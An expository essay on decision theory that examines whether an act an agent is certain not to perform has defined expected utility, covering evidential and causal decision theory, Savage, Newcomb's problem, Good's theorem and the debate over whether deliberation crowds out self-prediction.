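# Acts of probability zero in decision theory: whether an act the agent is certain not to perform has well-defined consequences

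## Why an act of probability zero is a problem for expected utility

The standard formulas for the value of an act fail when the agent gives that act probability zero, usually because it is certain that it will not perform it. For example, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and is certain that it will take whichever is better. The $10 note is obviously better, so the agent is certain that it will not take the $5. But it was meant to choose the $10 by comparing it with the $5, and the usual way of calculating what the $5 is worth involves dividing by the probability of taking it, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this choice in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, to show how self-knowledge interferes with evaluating alternatives.

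In expected utility theory, an act, or option, is one of the things the agent is choosing between. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and a state is something outside the agent's control that affects the outcome, such as whether one of the notes is a forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats all of these as propositions, so the act of taking the $5 is the proposition that the agent takes the $5, which is true or false like any other. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. Theorists usually take these probabilities to be credences, though the mathematics also allows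 objective chances.

Everything turns on what it is to suppose an act. Probability theory has a ready answer, the ratio formula for conditional probability:

P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A)

The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A & B) divided by P(A), and this formula applies only when P(A) is above 0. Let A be the act of taking the $5 and B the proposition that the agent ends up $5 richer. P(A) is 0, and A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, so P(A & B) is also 0 and the formula gives 0/0. This has no defined value, because any number multiplied by 0 gives 0. The agent's credences therefore do not determine how likely it is to end up $5 richer if it takes the $5, or even $500 richer.

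The agent also cannot ignore the options whose expected utility is undefined and pick the best of the rest. If it were certain, for some bad reason, that it would take the $5, then taking the $5 would be the only option with a defined expected utility. The agent would therefore take the $5, and its certainty would turn out to be correct.

### Evidential and causal formulas

Richard Jeffrey built the ratio formula into the theory that philosophers now call evidential decision theory (EDT). Take a list of states S of which exactly one is true. The value of an act is

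V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A & S), summed over the states S.

V(A) measures how much one would welcome the news that one is performing A. If P(A) = 0, every weight in the sum is undefined, so V(A) is undefined too.

Many philosophers turned against EDT because of a different problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone.

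| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that the prediction is right, conditional on either choice, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility. Taking only the opaque box then has an evidential value of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both boxes has an evidential value of 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, although the money is already in place and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table.

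Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about and disregards what the act is merely a sign of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several versions, and the one that David Lewis published in 1981 is the most useful here. Lewis's formula uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, causally on what it now does. The value of an act is

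U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box either contains a million dollars or is empty. If the agent's credence that it contains the million is x, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000x and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, so taking both is better for every x.

P(A) does not appear in Lewis's formula, so CDT may look safe from the division by zero. The division is inside V(A & K). An act and a dependency hypothesis together need not settle everything the agent cares about, since the hypothesis may fix only the chances of various consequences. In that case V(A & K) is itself an average over consequences C, and Brian Skyrms's version of the theory writes it out:

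V(A & K) = Σ P(C | A & K) · V(A & K & C), summed over the consequences C.

The ratio formula gives each of these weights the denominator P(A & K). If P(A) = 0, then P(A & K) = 0 for every K, so U(A) is undefined, like V(A).

CDT can fail even where EDT does not. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks the predictor is infallible but has not decided what to do. The agent gives some probability to taking both boxes and some to the million being there, but none to both being true. Jeffrey's formula weights that combination by P(K | A), which is 0, so it drops out of the sum. Lewis's formula weights it by P(K), which is positive, so the formula needs a value for it. Causal theorists want that value to be $1,001,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that a prediction certain to be accurate does not weaken the case for taking both boxes. But the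 $1,001,000 figure cannot be computed from the agent's credences. Lewis held that a reasonable agent never lets the probability of such a combination fall to zero.

### Savage's table of outcomes

The difficulty does not arise in an earlier theory by the statistician Leonard Savage. For Savage, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Whoever sets up the problem fills in a table of outcomes like the one for Newcomb's problem. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome in the table. This calculation involves no conditional probability or division, and it does not require the act to have a probability. The agent with the two notes sees $5 in one row and $10 in the other and takes the $10, and its certainty about what it will do does not affect the calculation.

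This works because Savage's table stipulates what the ratio formula could not supply. The standard presentation includes the assumption that no state rules out any act, so every cell of the table describes something possible. The choice of states also matters. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who lists the states "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun in each, and concludes that studying is pointless. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether the student passes. The student needs states that are independent of the acts, and picking them requires already knowing something about what studying would do.

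An act and a state do not always determine an outcome, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who refuses a $100 bet on a coin toss, after which nobody tosses the coin. There seems to be no fact about whether he would have won. Lewis, Skyrms and Sobel therefore let the state determine the chances of outcomes instead of a definite outcome. *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* explains that Lewis denied there is always a fact about what would have happened under an untaken option, but accepted that there is a fact about what the chances would have been. The usual way to obtain those chances is to conditionalise the state's chance function on the act. If the act has zero chance of occurring in that state, the result is again 0/0, now as a ratio of chances.

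The table's entries for an act of probability zero cannot be checked against the agent's unconditional credences. Savage's formula and Jeffrey's agree when the acts are probabilistically independent of the states and each entry in the table matches the probability of the outcome given the act and the state. Both conditions are stated as ratios with P(A) and P(A & S) as denominators, so neither can be checked when P(A) is zero. The entries for such an act must come from another source, such as knowledge of causes, counterfactuals (statements about what would be true if something were so), or conditional probabilities that the agent has without deriving them from ratios.

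### Where the zero comes from

In the choice between the notes, the agent assigns probability zero to taking the $5 because it is confident in its own rationality. It knows its preferences and knows that it always acts on them, so it deduces what it will do. But it has no reason to rule out the $5 until it has compared the notes and found the $10 to be better, and assigning probability zero to taking the $5 undermines that comparison.

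Physical determinism can give an act probability zero for reasons unrelated to rationality. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will perform exactly one action, and a sufficiently accurate probabilistic description of the procedure and its environment assigns probability zero to every other action, however good. A badly designed agent that is going to take the $5 would, using this description, assign probability zero to taking the $10. They mention making the agent uncertain of what it will do as a possible remedy, but find it unsatisfactory.

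Most agents who believe in determinism do not know which act the past has determined, so they give each option positive credence. This keeps Jeffrey's formula well defined but not Lewis's, because some hypotheses to which the agent gives positive credence may entail that it performs one act, and these are inconsistent with its performing another. *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) argues that an inconsistent pair of act and state has no sensible utility, while the reasoning that favours taking both of Newcomb's boxes gives such pairs positive weight. Multiplying an undefined utility by a positive weight makes the whole sum undefined, even if the agent thinks it merely possible that its choice is predetermined.

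A program with access to its own source code can prove that it will not perform an act, and so assign that act probability zero. If it proves that it will output "10", then "the program outputs 5" contradicts a theorem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the program must then reason about what would follow from a logical impossibility, which most accounts of counterfactuals do not cover. They also construct an agent that takes $5 instead of $10 because of a valid proof.

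An act's probability can be zero in the sense of chance or in the sense of credence. A vending machine wired to dispense $10 notes has zero chance of dispensing a $5 note, but a customer who has not seen the wiring may reasonably have a credence of one half that it will. An overconfident agent can have zero credence in an act that it has a fair chance of performing. Jeffrey's formula uses credences, so it works for the customer but breaks down for the overconfident agent. Neither kind of zero implies impossibility. A spinner on a continuous dial has probability zero of stopping at any exact point, but it does stop at one. In *More on wagers for the perfectly rational*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) regards conditioning on such a point as a technical problem and conditioning on something with no possible instances as nonsense. If he is right, a better mathematical definition of conditional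 probability might handle the spinner without helping with an act that contradicts the agent's nature.

### Pruss's puzzle about perfect rationality

Pruss came to that remark through a series of blog posts in April 2026 about an agent who is certain of its own rationality. In the 14 April post, *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, Pruss (2026) imagines being such an agent. He will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, and he can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4. Leaving it fair has an expected value of $3 and loading it $2, so he leaves it fair. But a perfectly rational agent is certain to do this, so the probability of loading the coin is zero and the $2 figure is meaningless. Without that figure, he cannot decide. If he cannot decide, there is no guarantee that he will leave the coin fair, so the probability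 of loading it is no longer zero and the $2 figure is meaningful again. Pruss expects the causal theorist to reach the same problem after a longer calculation.

Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, posted on 23 April, gives two reasons for not being content with the natural reply that nobody is perfectly rational and people slip, so every option has some probability and the denominators are positive. The first is a choice between a doughnut and a year of torture. However imperfect he is, Pruss might well think that he has no chance at all of choosing the torture. Its expected utility is then undefined, and it is hard to say why the doughnut is the rational choice. He is not sure that this is a good objection, and puts more weight on the second reason, that decision theorists need to talk about perfect choosers even if there are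 none.

His example is Good's theorem, which I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational choice. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Without a forecast, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so one takes it. With a free and perfect forecast, one would take it only in rain, which raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

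The general proof is short. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, writes the value of choosing now and the value of choosing after an experiment with possible results e as

choosing now: max over A of Σₑ Σ_K P(K) P(e | K) U(A & K)

choosing afterwards: Σₑ max over A of Σ_K P(K) P(e | K) U(A & K)

The two differ only in whether one picks the best act before or after summing over the results. Picking the best act for each result is never worse than picking a single act for all of them.

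Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the experiment costs nothing and does not alter the states or the acts. It also assumes the agent is certain that it will revise its credences by conditionalising on the result and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Without these conditions, information can make the agent worse off. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would rather not learn who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, because the knowledge would spoil the novel. Skyrms's own case is a compulsive loser, who always picks the act with the lowest expected utility. In the umbrella example, the loser leaves the umbrella at home if there is no forecast, which is worth 4. With the forecast, he leaves it at home in the rain and carries it in the sunshine, which is worth 2.

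The theorem is about perfect agents, who are certain to choose well. When the forecast is for rain, such an agent is certain to take the umbrella, so going without it has probability zero. Pruss accepts that the theorem is true as mathematics, but doubts that one can apply it without making sense of the agent it describes. He thinks one could probably restate it for imperfect agents who come closer and closer to perfection, but he would prefer not to have to.

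How strongly this counts against the reply from imperfection depends on the decision theory. Good's proof uses Savage's table, which stipulates that going without the umbrella in the rain has value 0, so the perfect chooser poses no problem there. In EDT, the theorem fails whether or not the chooser is perfect. Skyrms shows this with a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer. The evidential theorist refuses to look because she expects that she would then take both boxes whatever she saw, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. Pruss's argument has most force against causal theories like those of Lewis and Skyrms. The theorem holds in these theories, but Skyrms's extension of it requires that the experiment make no difference to the probability of a consequence given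 the act and the state. If the agent is certain not to perform an act after a given result, that probability is 0/0 for that act after that result.

In the post of 24 April, the reward depends on whether the agent is rational. A fair coin decides two wagers. The first pays only on heads, $1 to a perfectly rational agent and $3 to anyone else. The second pays only on tails, $2 to a perfectly rational agent and $1 to anyone else. A perfectly rational agent should clearly take the second, which is worth $1 to it, while the first is worth 50 cents. But if the agent is certain that it is perfectly rational, the value of the first wager is undefined. Pruss then asks what that value should be. Only an imperfect agent would take the first wager, and such an agent can expect $1.50 from it, so the most natural choice is $1.50, which makes the wrong wager look better.

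Making the agent slightly unsure of its own rationality does not solve the problem. If the agent is only 99 per cent sure that it is perfectly rational, both evidential values now exist, but they are still $1.50 for the first wager and $1 for the second, because taking the first would still show that the agent is imperfect. Lewis's formula gives the first wager no value, because it requires a value for taking that wager while being perfectly rational, and a perfectly rational agent never takes it if the second wager is the rational choice.

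A commenter on the post proposed treating perfect rationality like a coloured token that each agent receives before choosing and cannot exchange. That amounts to using Savage's table. The first wager is then worth 0.99 × $0.50 + 0.01 × $1.50, or 51 cents, and the second 99.5 cents, so the second is correctly ranked higher. The figure of 50 cents for a perfectly rational agent who takes the first wager follows from the rules of the game, and most people would readily accept it. Pruss replied that it describes an agent who cannot exist. A comment under his post of 14 April shows why this matters. If the coin-loading case paid an extra cent for being perfectly rational by nature, the agent could count on that cent, so loading the coin would be worth $2.01. But an agent that loaded the coin would not be perfectly rational, so loading it would be worth $2.00. The rules do not determine which feature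 of the agent to hold fixed.

Another commenter, Dominic McCarty, gave a version of the story that does not involve rationality. A person can choose a guaranteed $2 or a guaranteed $1, and has learned from an infallible source that he will not take the $2. Pruss agreed that this is a serious problem if the person chooses deterministically. He suspects that determinism lies behind his own puzzle too, since a perfectly rational agent behaves like a deterministic one except when its best options tie. If the person chooses indeterministically, Pruss thinks the story is impossible, because the information that he will not take the $2 depends on his choice, so he cannot also rely on it in making that choice. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had already gone further, holding that an agent deliberating about an act should assign it no probability at all.

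## Whether a deliberating agent can be certain of its own choice

The division by zero would never arise if an agent could not assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. The agent with the two notes would then have no credence at all, not even zero, that it will take the $5. Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that someone who is deciding what to do cannot at the same time predict the decision. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Both are about the choice the agent is making now, and most defenders allow it to predict other people's choices and its own later ones.

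Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects to this wording of the weak thesis because something with probability 0, like the spinner's stopping at an exact point, may still be possible. He gives the example of a fair coin tossed forever, where the proportion of heads converges to one half with probability 1 but might not do so. Levi calls a proposition a serious possibility if it is consistent with everything the agent fully believes, and his own weak thesis is that every option must be a serious possibility. This rules out certainty about one's choice but still allows an option to have probability 0. Keeping the zero out of Jeffrey's formula in every case requires the strong thesis.

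The strong thesis also removes credences about much else. If E is anything whose probability depends on whether the agent does A, the probability calculus gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

so an agent with a credence in E and the two conditional credences also has a credence in A. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), a long criticism of the thesis, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if he goes to Iraq. Suppose his credence that she will worry is 0.9 if he goes to Iraq, 0.1 if he goes to Italy, and 0.3 overall. His credence that he will go to Iraq must then be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. If he may not have that credence while deliberating, he may not have the credence of 0.3 about his wife either.

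### Betting on one's own act

Spohn and Levi both rely on the traditional view that an agent's credence in a proposition is its betting rate on that proposition. A bet on a proposition has a price, which the agent pays whatever happens, and a stake, which the agent receives if the proposition is true. The bet is fair if the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell it, and the betting rate is the price of a fair bet divided by its stake. For example, someone who thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it rains has a betting rate of 0.45 for rain, and on this view a credence of 0.45. The rate should be the same for large and small bets, as long as prices and stakes are amounts of utility.

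Spohn argued in 1977 that there is no betting rate that measures an agent's credence in its own acts. Suppose act A is worth 8 to the agent and act B is worth 10. The agent will refuse a bet on A with a stake of 20 and a price of 19, because taking the bet and doing A yields 8 + 1 = 9, while refusing it and doing B yields 10. But it will accept a bet on A with a stake of 100 and a price of 95, because taking that bet and doing A yields 8 + 5 = 13. The price is 0.95 of the stake in both bets, so an agent with a credence above 0.95 should accept both, and an agent with a lower credence should refuse both. This agent accepts only the second because it bets on A only when the net gain exceeds 2, the difference in worth between B and A.

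As Rabinowicz points out, the agent should accept the larger bet only if it is confident that it will then do A. If it accepted and then did B, it would be left with 10 − 95 = −85. If it is sure to do B after refusing, accepting is better only if its credence that it will do A after accepting is above 95/98, or about 97 per cent. Rabinowicz takes Spohn to be assuming that the agent is certain of its own rationality. But an agent that is certain of this and can work out which act is rational is also certain what it will do, which the weak thesis rules out.

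Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. Before anyone offers a bet, the agent thinks it will probably not do A, since B is better. Once someone offers the larger bet, the agent thinks it will probably take the bet and do A. The offer has changed the credence that the bet was supposed to measure, so the credence cannot be a standing disposition to accept such offers.

The repaired argument also counts against credences about future acts, since a bet on what one will do next week gives one a reason to do it. Levi does not want that result. Spohn entertained it in 1978 but later allowed agents to have credences about their future acts. Rabinowicz suggests protecting these credences by imagining bets that the agent forgets as soon as it makes them, so that they cannot affect its later motives. This does not protect credences about the present choice, because an agent that bets and acts at the same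 moment has no time to forget the bet.

Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but he denies that this means it has no credences for them, since a credence is a strength of belief and betting is only one way of revealing it. The offer of a bet can also change credences about other things. If a stranger offers someone a bet on a horse, that person may suspect that the stranger knows something and become less confident in the horse, but they still had a credence about the horse before the offer.

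Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal an agent's credence in its own act without changing it. The agent undertakes to buy or sell a bet on A, whichever the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. Suppose its credence in A is 0.3 and the stake is 100. At a price of 40, buying has an expected value of −10 and selling has one of 10. At a price of 20, buying has an expected value of 10 and selling has one of −10. Only at 30 are both zero. If the agent judges the arrangement by the worse of the two values, it will accept only at 30, which reveals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of what the other party will demand, and that an agent following Levi's rule for choosing under uncertainty would reject the arrangement even at 30. The arrangement would therefore seldom work for measuring credences, but it is one way a credence about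 one's own act could guide one's betting.

### Levi's argument from certainty

Levi's argument is about a bet on the better act. Take the same choice between A, worth 8, and B, worth 10, and offer the agent a bet on B with a stake of 100 and a price of c. It now has four options:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do B | 110 − c | 10 |
| Do A | 8 − c | 8 |

At any price below 100, the best option is to take the bet and do B. At exactly 100 this is as good as doing B without the bet, and at any higher price it is worse. The agent will therefore pay up to the full stake, and its betting rate for B is 1. The argument continues as follows:

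1. If the agent uses its credences about its options to calculate expected values, those credences equal its fair betting rates.
2. Its fair betting rate for B is 1, so it is certain that it will do B.
3. Doing A is then inconsistent with what it fully believes, so A is not a serious possibility.
4. By the weak thesis, every available option is a serious possibility, so A is not available. The only available options are the admissible ones, which are those that the principles of rational choice permit.
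5. The principles of rational choice therefore never exclude an available option.

Levi rejects the supposition that a deliberating agent has credences about its own options, because he thinks that principles of choice must sometimes have an option to exclude. He does not claim that having such credences would be contradictory. An agent could have them and not use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks that they would then be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

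The second step is the weakest. Levi infers certainty from the agent's willingness to pay the full stake for a bet. But if probabilities are ordinary real numbers, the full stake is also a fair price for a bet that the coin's proportion of heads will converge to one half, and by Levi's own account this convergence is not certain. So the betting rate alone does not show that the agent has ruled A out.

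Rabinowicz objects to the same step for a different reason. The table shows that the agent is willing to do B and pay 100 for a bet on B together, but it does not follow that the agent would pay 100 for the bet alone. If the agent had the slightest doubt that it would go on to do B, it would be risking 100 for no possible gain. Rabinowicz compares the agent to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but would not accelerate if he thought he might fail to change lanes.

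Levi replies that this doubt cannot arise. The offer of the bet doubles the number of options, and one of them is to take the bet and do B. To regard an act as an option is to be certain that one will do it if one chooses it. If the agent had to consider the bet on its own, its only options would be to take or refuse it, and it would not control whether it did A or B. Its preference for B would then be irrelevant, and it could have an ordinary credence that it would do B, but it would not be deliberating between A and B. Levi concludes that Rabinowicz's objection supports the thesis.

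Levi is right that these situations differ, but it is doubtful whether the rate of 1 in the first measures a belief. Suppose A and B are both worth 10, and the agent may bet on A or on B, but not both. By the reasoning of the table, it would pay the full stake for either bet and then do the act it had bet on. Rabinowicz points out that two incompatible acts would then each have a credence of 1. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, but replies that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets, and that when the acts are equally good we can determine only the rate for doing one or the other. But Rabinowicz's agent takes only one of the bets, and Levi does not explain why the method that gave B a rate of 1 should stop working when the acts are equally good. The more natural explanation is that the method measures how much the agent likes an act it can perform at will. Levi himself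 accepts that the rate in this situation does not reveal the agent's degree of belief that it will do the act.

Hájek also argues that a rational agent need not be certain that it is rational, and that its evidence probably does not justify such certainty. Even an agent certain that it will choose rationally may not yet know which act is rational, and until it works this out, the inferior options are serious possibilities. Levi could answer that an ideally rational agent sees at once which act is best. Hájek responds that such an agent does not deliberate, so rationality would crowd out deliberation. He also thinks that "available" is misleading, because someone who is certain they will order the red wine is still able to order the white.

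The agent choosing between the notes has worked out that it will take the $10. By Levi's standard, the $5 is no longer one of its options, and it has no choice left to make. Similarly, if Pruss is certain that he will not choose the year of torture, then the doughnut is his only option, and we don't need to explain why it is the rational choice. This avoids assigning probability zero to an option, but most people would say that Pruss had two options and chose the better one. Levi's view also requires the agent to stay uncertain while it compares its options, even if it already has good evidence of what it will do.

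### Whether credences about one's options have a use

Spohn has a simpler argument that does not involve betting. An agent chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is, so there is no reason to attribute to it probabilities for its own acts. Rabinowicz replies that an agent may have had a well-supported credence about its choice before it started deliberating, and starting to deliberate gives it no evidence against that credence. If the credence does no harm, it is hard to see why the agent should lose it. One might answer that the agent keeps the credence but does not use it in choosing. Sobel told Rabinowicz that this is common sense, because if someone interrupted us while we were deliberating and asked what we would do, we would find that we already had an opinion.

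Rabinowicz also thinks that an agent can use these credences to judge which options are not worth much thought, and that they help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man knows that Death, who is good at predicting where he will go, is waiting for him in one of two cities. The more he inclines towards one city, the more likely it becomes that Death is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other. Spohn replies that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation, and he doubts that there is an adequate theory of that process.

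Knowledge of one's own choice does seem to cause trouble in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Some people have argued that two rational and identical players should cooperate, because whatever one does the other will do too. Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, suggests that, whether or not this argument is sound, the example points to a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision. He advises theorists not to assume that players know their own choices. A player who knows that she and the other player will both defect, for instance, has already ruled out mutual cooperation and cannot ask whether it would have been better. But Gilboa's advice is about what a theorist should assume, and it is compatible with a player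 having a credence of 0.7 that she will defect.

Hájek argues that forbidding even intermediate credences conflicts with the usual rules for updating credences. Suppose that in the morning someone has a credence of one half that he will order red wine with dinner. On the strong thesis, this credence disappears when he starts to think about the wine list, and another appears once he has decided. Neither change comes from conditionalising on evidence, or even from responding to it. He also seems able to compare the probabilities of his options while he deliberates. He is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and less likely still to order a shot of petrol. Hájek adds the case of someone who forms credences about what a particular person will choose and then discovers that he is that person. It would be strange if this discovery made his credences vanish.

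James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, holds that deliberating agents need credences about their own acts (2002 and 2007, quoted at length in Liu and Price's 2019 paper *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*). He agrees with Spohn that the probability of an act must play no part in calculating the act's value, since "I am likely to do it, so I should" is a bad argument. But he thinks such probabilities are needed to explain how a decision leads to an act. An agent that controls whether it does A is certain that it will do A if it decides to and will not if it decides not to. If it also has credences about what it will decide, it must have credences about what it will do.

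In Joyce's account, a belief about one's own decision, unlike other beliefs, can make itself true. As the agent comes to see A as the better act, it becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and this growing confidence is evidence that it will. While deliberating, the agent may ignore any other evidence about what it is likely to do. Deliberation ordinarily ends when the agent is certain of one decision and so has a credence of zero in the rejected act. This usually does no harm, because the agent has already compared its options. But an agent that starts out certain of its own rationality and can see at once which act is best has no earlier stage at which it gives both acts positive credence.

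Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. They start from Frank Ramsey, who defined credences by the bets an agent would accept. Ramsey assumes that the agent can choose as it pleases and that its choices reveal its credences. A bet on one of those choices merely adds a reward for making it, so it reveals nothing about belief. On Ramsey's account, then, an agent has no credence about its present choice, and an intention is different from a belief. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. Both sides agree that whatever guides a decision is not an ordinary prediction from evidence, but they differ over whether to call it a belief.

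In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) respond to Hájek's complaint about credences that disappear during deliberation. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it, then finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time it would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, but she has no new credence yet. Such gaps are common because real agents need time to revise their beliefs, and deliberation may be another cause of them. The comparison only partly answers Hájek, because Marple's credence changes in response to evidence and a deliberator's need not. Liu and Price accept this difference and explain it separately.

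That explanation comes from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. To find out whether I believe that it is raining, I normally consider the weather, not my state of mind. Similarly, to find out what I am about to do, I normally consider what I have reason to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house asking a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it. While the guest is deciding, the second question amounts to the first. His phone might predict his order from his past breakfasts, but Liu and Price do not count that prediction as part of the guest's own view of what to do, because the phone takes no responsibility for the order. One could still attribute the prediction to the guest and his phone taken together.

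Much of the dispute probably depends on what counts as a credence, but this does not settle which numbers one may put into Jeffrey's formula. If the guest still has last night's credence of 0.75 that he will order toast, or has the phone's estimate, P(A) is positive and the ratios exist. But if the phone has correctly calculated that he never orders toast, P(A) may be zero, whether or not its estimate counts as a credence.

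Katia Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek in the same journal issue, uses a different kind of example. Someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, but if she believes she will keep going, she does so against her evidence. In a second case, she is sure to train properly, but the race allocates places by lottery and she has a 30 per cent chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but the runner should treat them differently, because she controls whether she keeps training and not whether she wins a place. If she thinks about her training as she thinks about the lottery, she makes a mistake that may cause her to fail.

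Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out, so the runner can still have a credence that she will fail. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, needs to know how often people fail so that she can arrange support. Perhaps the runner's credence that she will fail should be lower than the statistics suggest, or perhaps it should match them but be less firm. Vavova offers these only as sketches. Her cases also differ from the ones in which an act gets probability zero. The doubt is about whether the runner will stick to a plan over many months, and Levi would say that finishing the training is not yet an option for her, because she is not certain that she will do it if she chooses to. Vavova herself sees no problem with easy choices such as which wine to order, and taking a $10 note is just as easy.

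### What the thesis achieves

If the strong thesis is true, the agent with the two notes assigns no probability to taking the $5, not even zero. The ratio P(A & B) / P(A) is still undefined, because it has no denominator. The agent also assigns no probability to taking the $10, so it cannot use the ratio formula to calculate the value of either act. If it had assigned probability zero to taking the $5, it could still have calculated the value of taking the $10.

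An evidential theorist can reply that EDT needs the probability of each consequence given each act, which an agent can have without having a probability for the act. Ramsey had already remarked that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without having a definite degree of belief in p. Spohn suggested this reply, and Rabinowicz develops it. The agent's probabilities may have gaps, as long as one could fill them with coherent values that satisfy the ratio formula wherever the condition has positive probability. Jeffrey's original theory does not allow these gaps, because it derives a probability for every proposition, including acts, from the agent's preferences. To allow them, one would have to weaken the theory's assumptions about preference.

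Consistency alone does not settle whether taking the $5 note would make the agent $5 or $500 richer, because both answers are consistent with the agent's unconditional probabilities. The agent's knowledge of banknotes rules out $500, and the theory has to explain how that knowledge fixes a conditional probability that is not a ratio of unconditional probabilities.

Too many conditional probabilities can also bring back the probability of the act. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem an agent is 90 per cent confident that the prediction is right, conditional on either choice, and also 90 per cent confident that it is right, conditional on either prediction. Let a be its credence that it will take only the opaque box and m its credence that the million is there. Then

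a = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)

m = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

and the only solution is a = m = 0.5. An agent that obeys the strong thesis cannot have all of these conditional credences. Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem normally specifies how likely each choice is given each prediction. To work out how likely each prediction is given each choice, one then needs unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and these bring back probabilities for the choices. He concludes that it is not a proper decision problem. The objection does not apply if the problem specifies from the start how likely the prediction is to be right given each choice, as many versions do.

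CDT fares no better under the strong thesis, because Lewis's formula needs an unconditional P(K), which in Newcomb's problem implies a probability for the act. If the agent's credence that the million is there is x, and it thinks the predictor is 90 per cent reliable given either choice, then its credence that it will take only the opaque box must be (x − 0.1) / 0.8. The strong thesis therefore rules out any value of x. The causal theorist can still reply that taking both boxes is better whatever x is, but most decisions have no option that is better in every state. According to Levi, the surviving theories start from the probabilities of consequences given acts, and they include Savage's, where the states are independent of the acts.

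The thesis is also limited to an agent's credences in its present options, so it does not apply to the zero chance of a predetermined act or the zero probability that an outside observer assigns to an act. Nor does it help with Good's theorem, where a perfect agent is certain now that it will take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain. Levi allows an agent to predict its later choices in this way, and the agent still needs a value for going without the umbrella to know that its later choice will be the right one.

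## Giving every act a small positive probability

The agent with the two notes can assign a credence to each option without dividing by zero, as long as neither credence is zero. Suppose it gives a credence of one in a billion to taking the $5, and the same credence to taking the $5 and ending up $5 richer. The ratio is 1, as it would be with larger credences, because the numerator shrinks along with the denominator.

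Lewis's version of CDT needs P(A & K) to be positive for every act A and every dependency hypothesis K that the agent thinks might be true. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) explains that Lewis therefore has to assume that the agent is never absolutely certain that such a combination is false. Lewis defended the assumption by calling absolute certainty "tantamount to firm resolve never to change your mind", which he thought objectionable.

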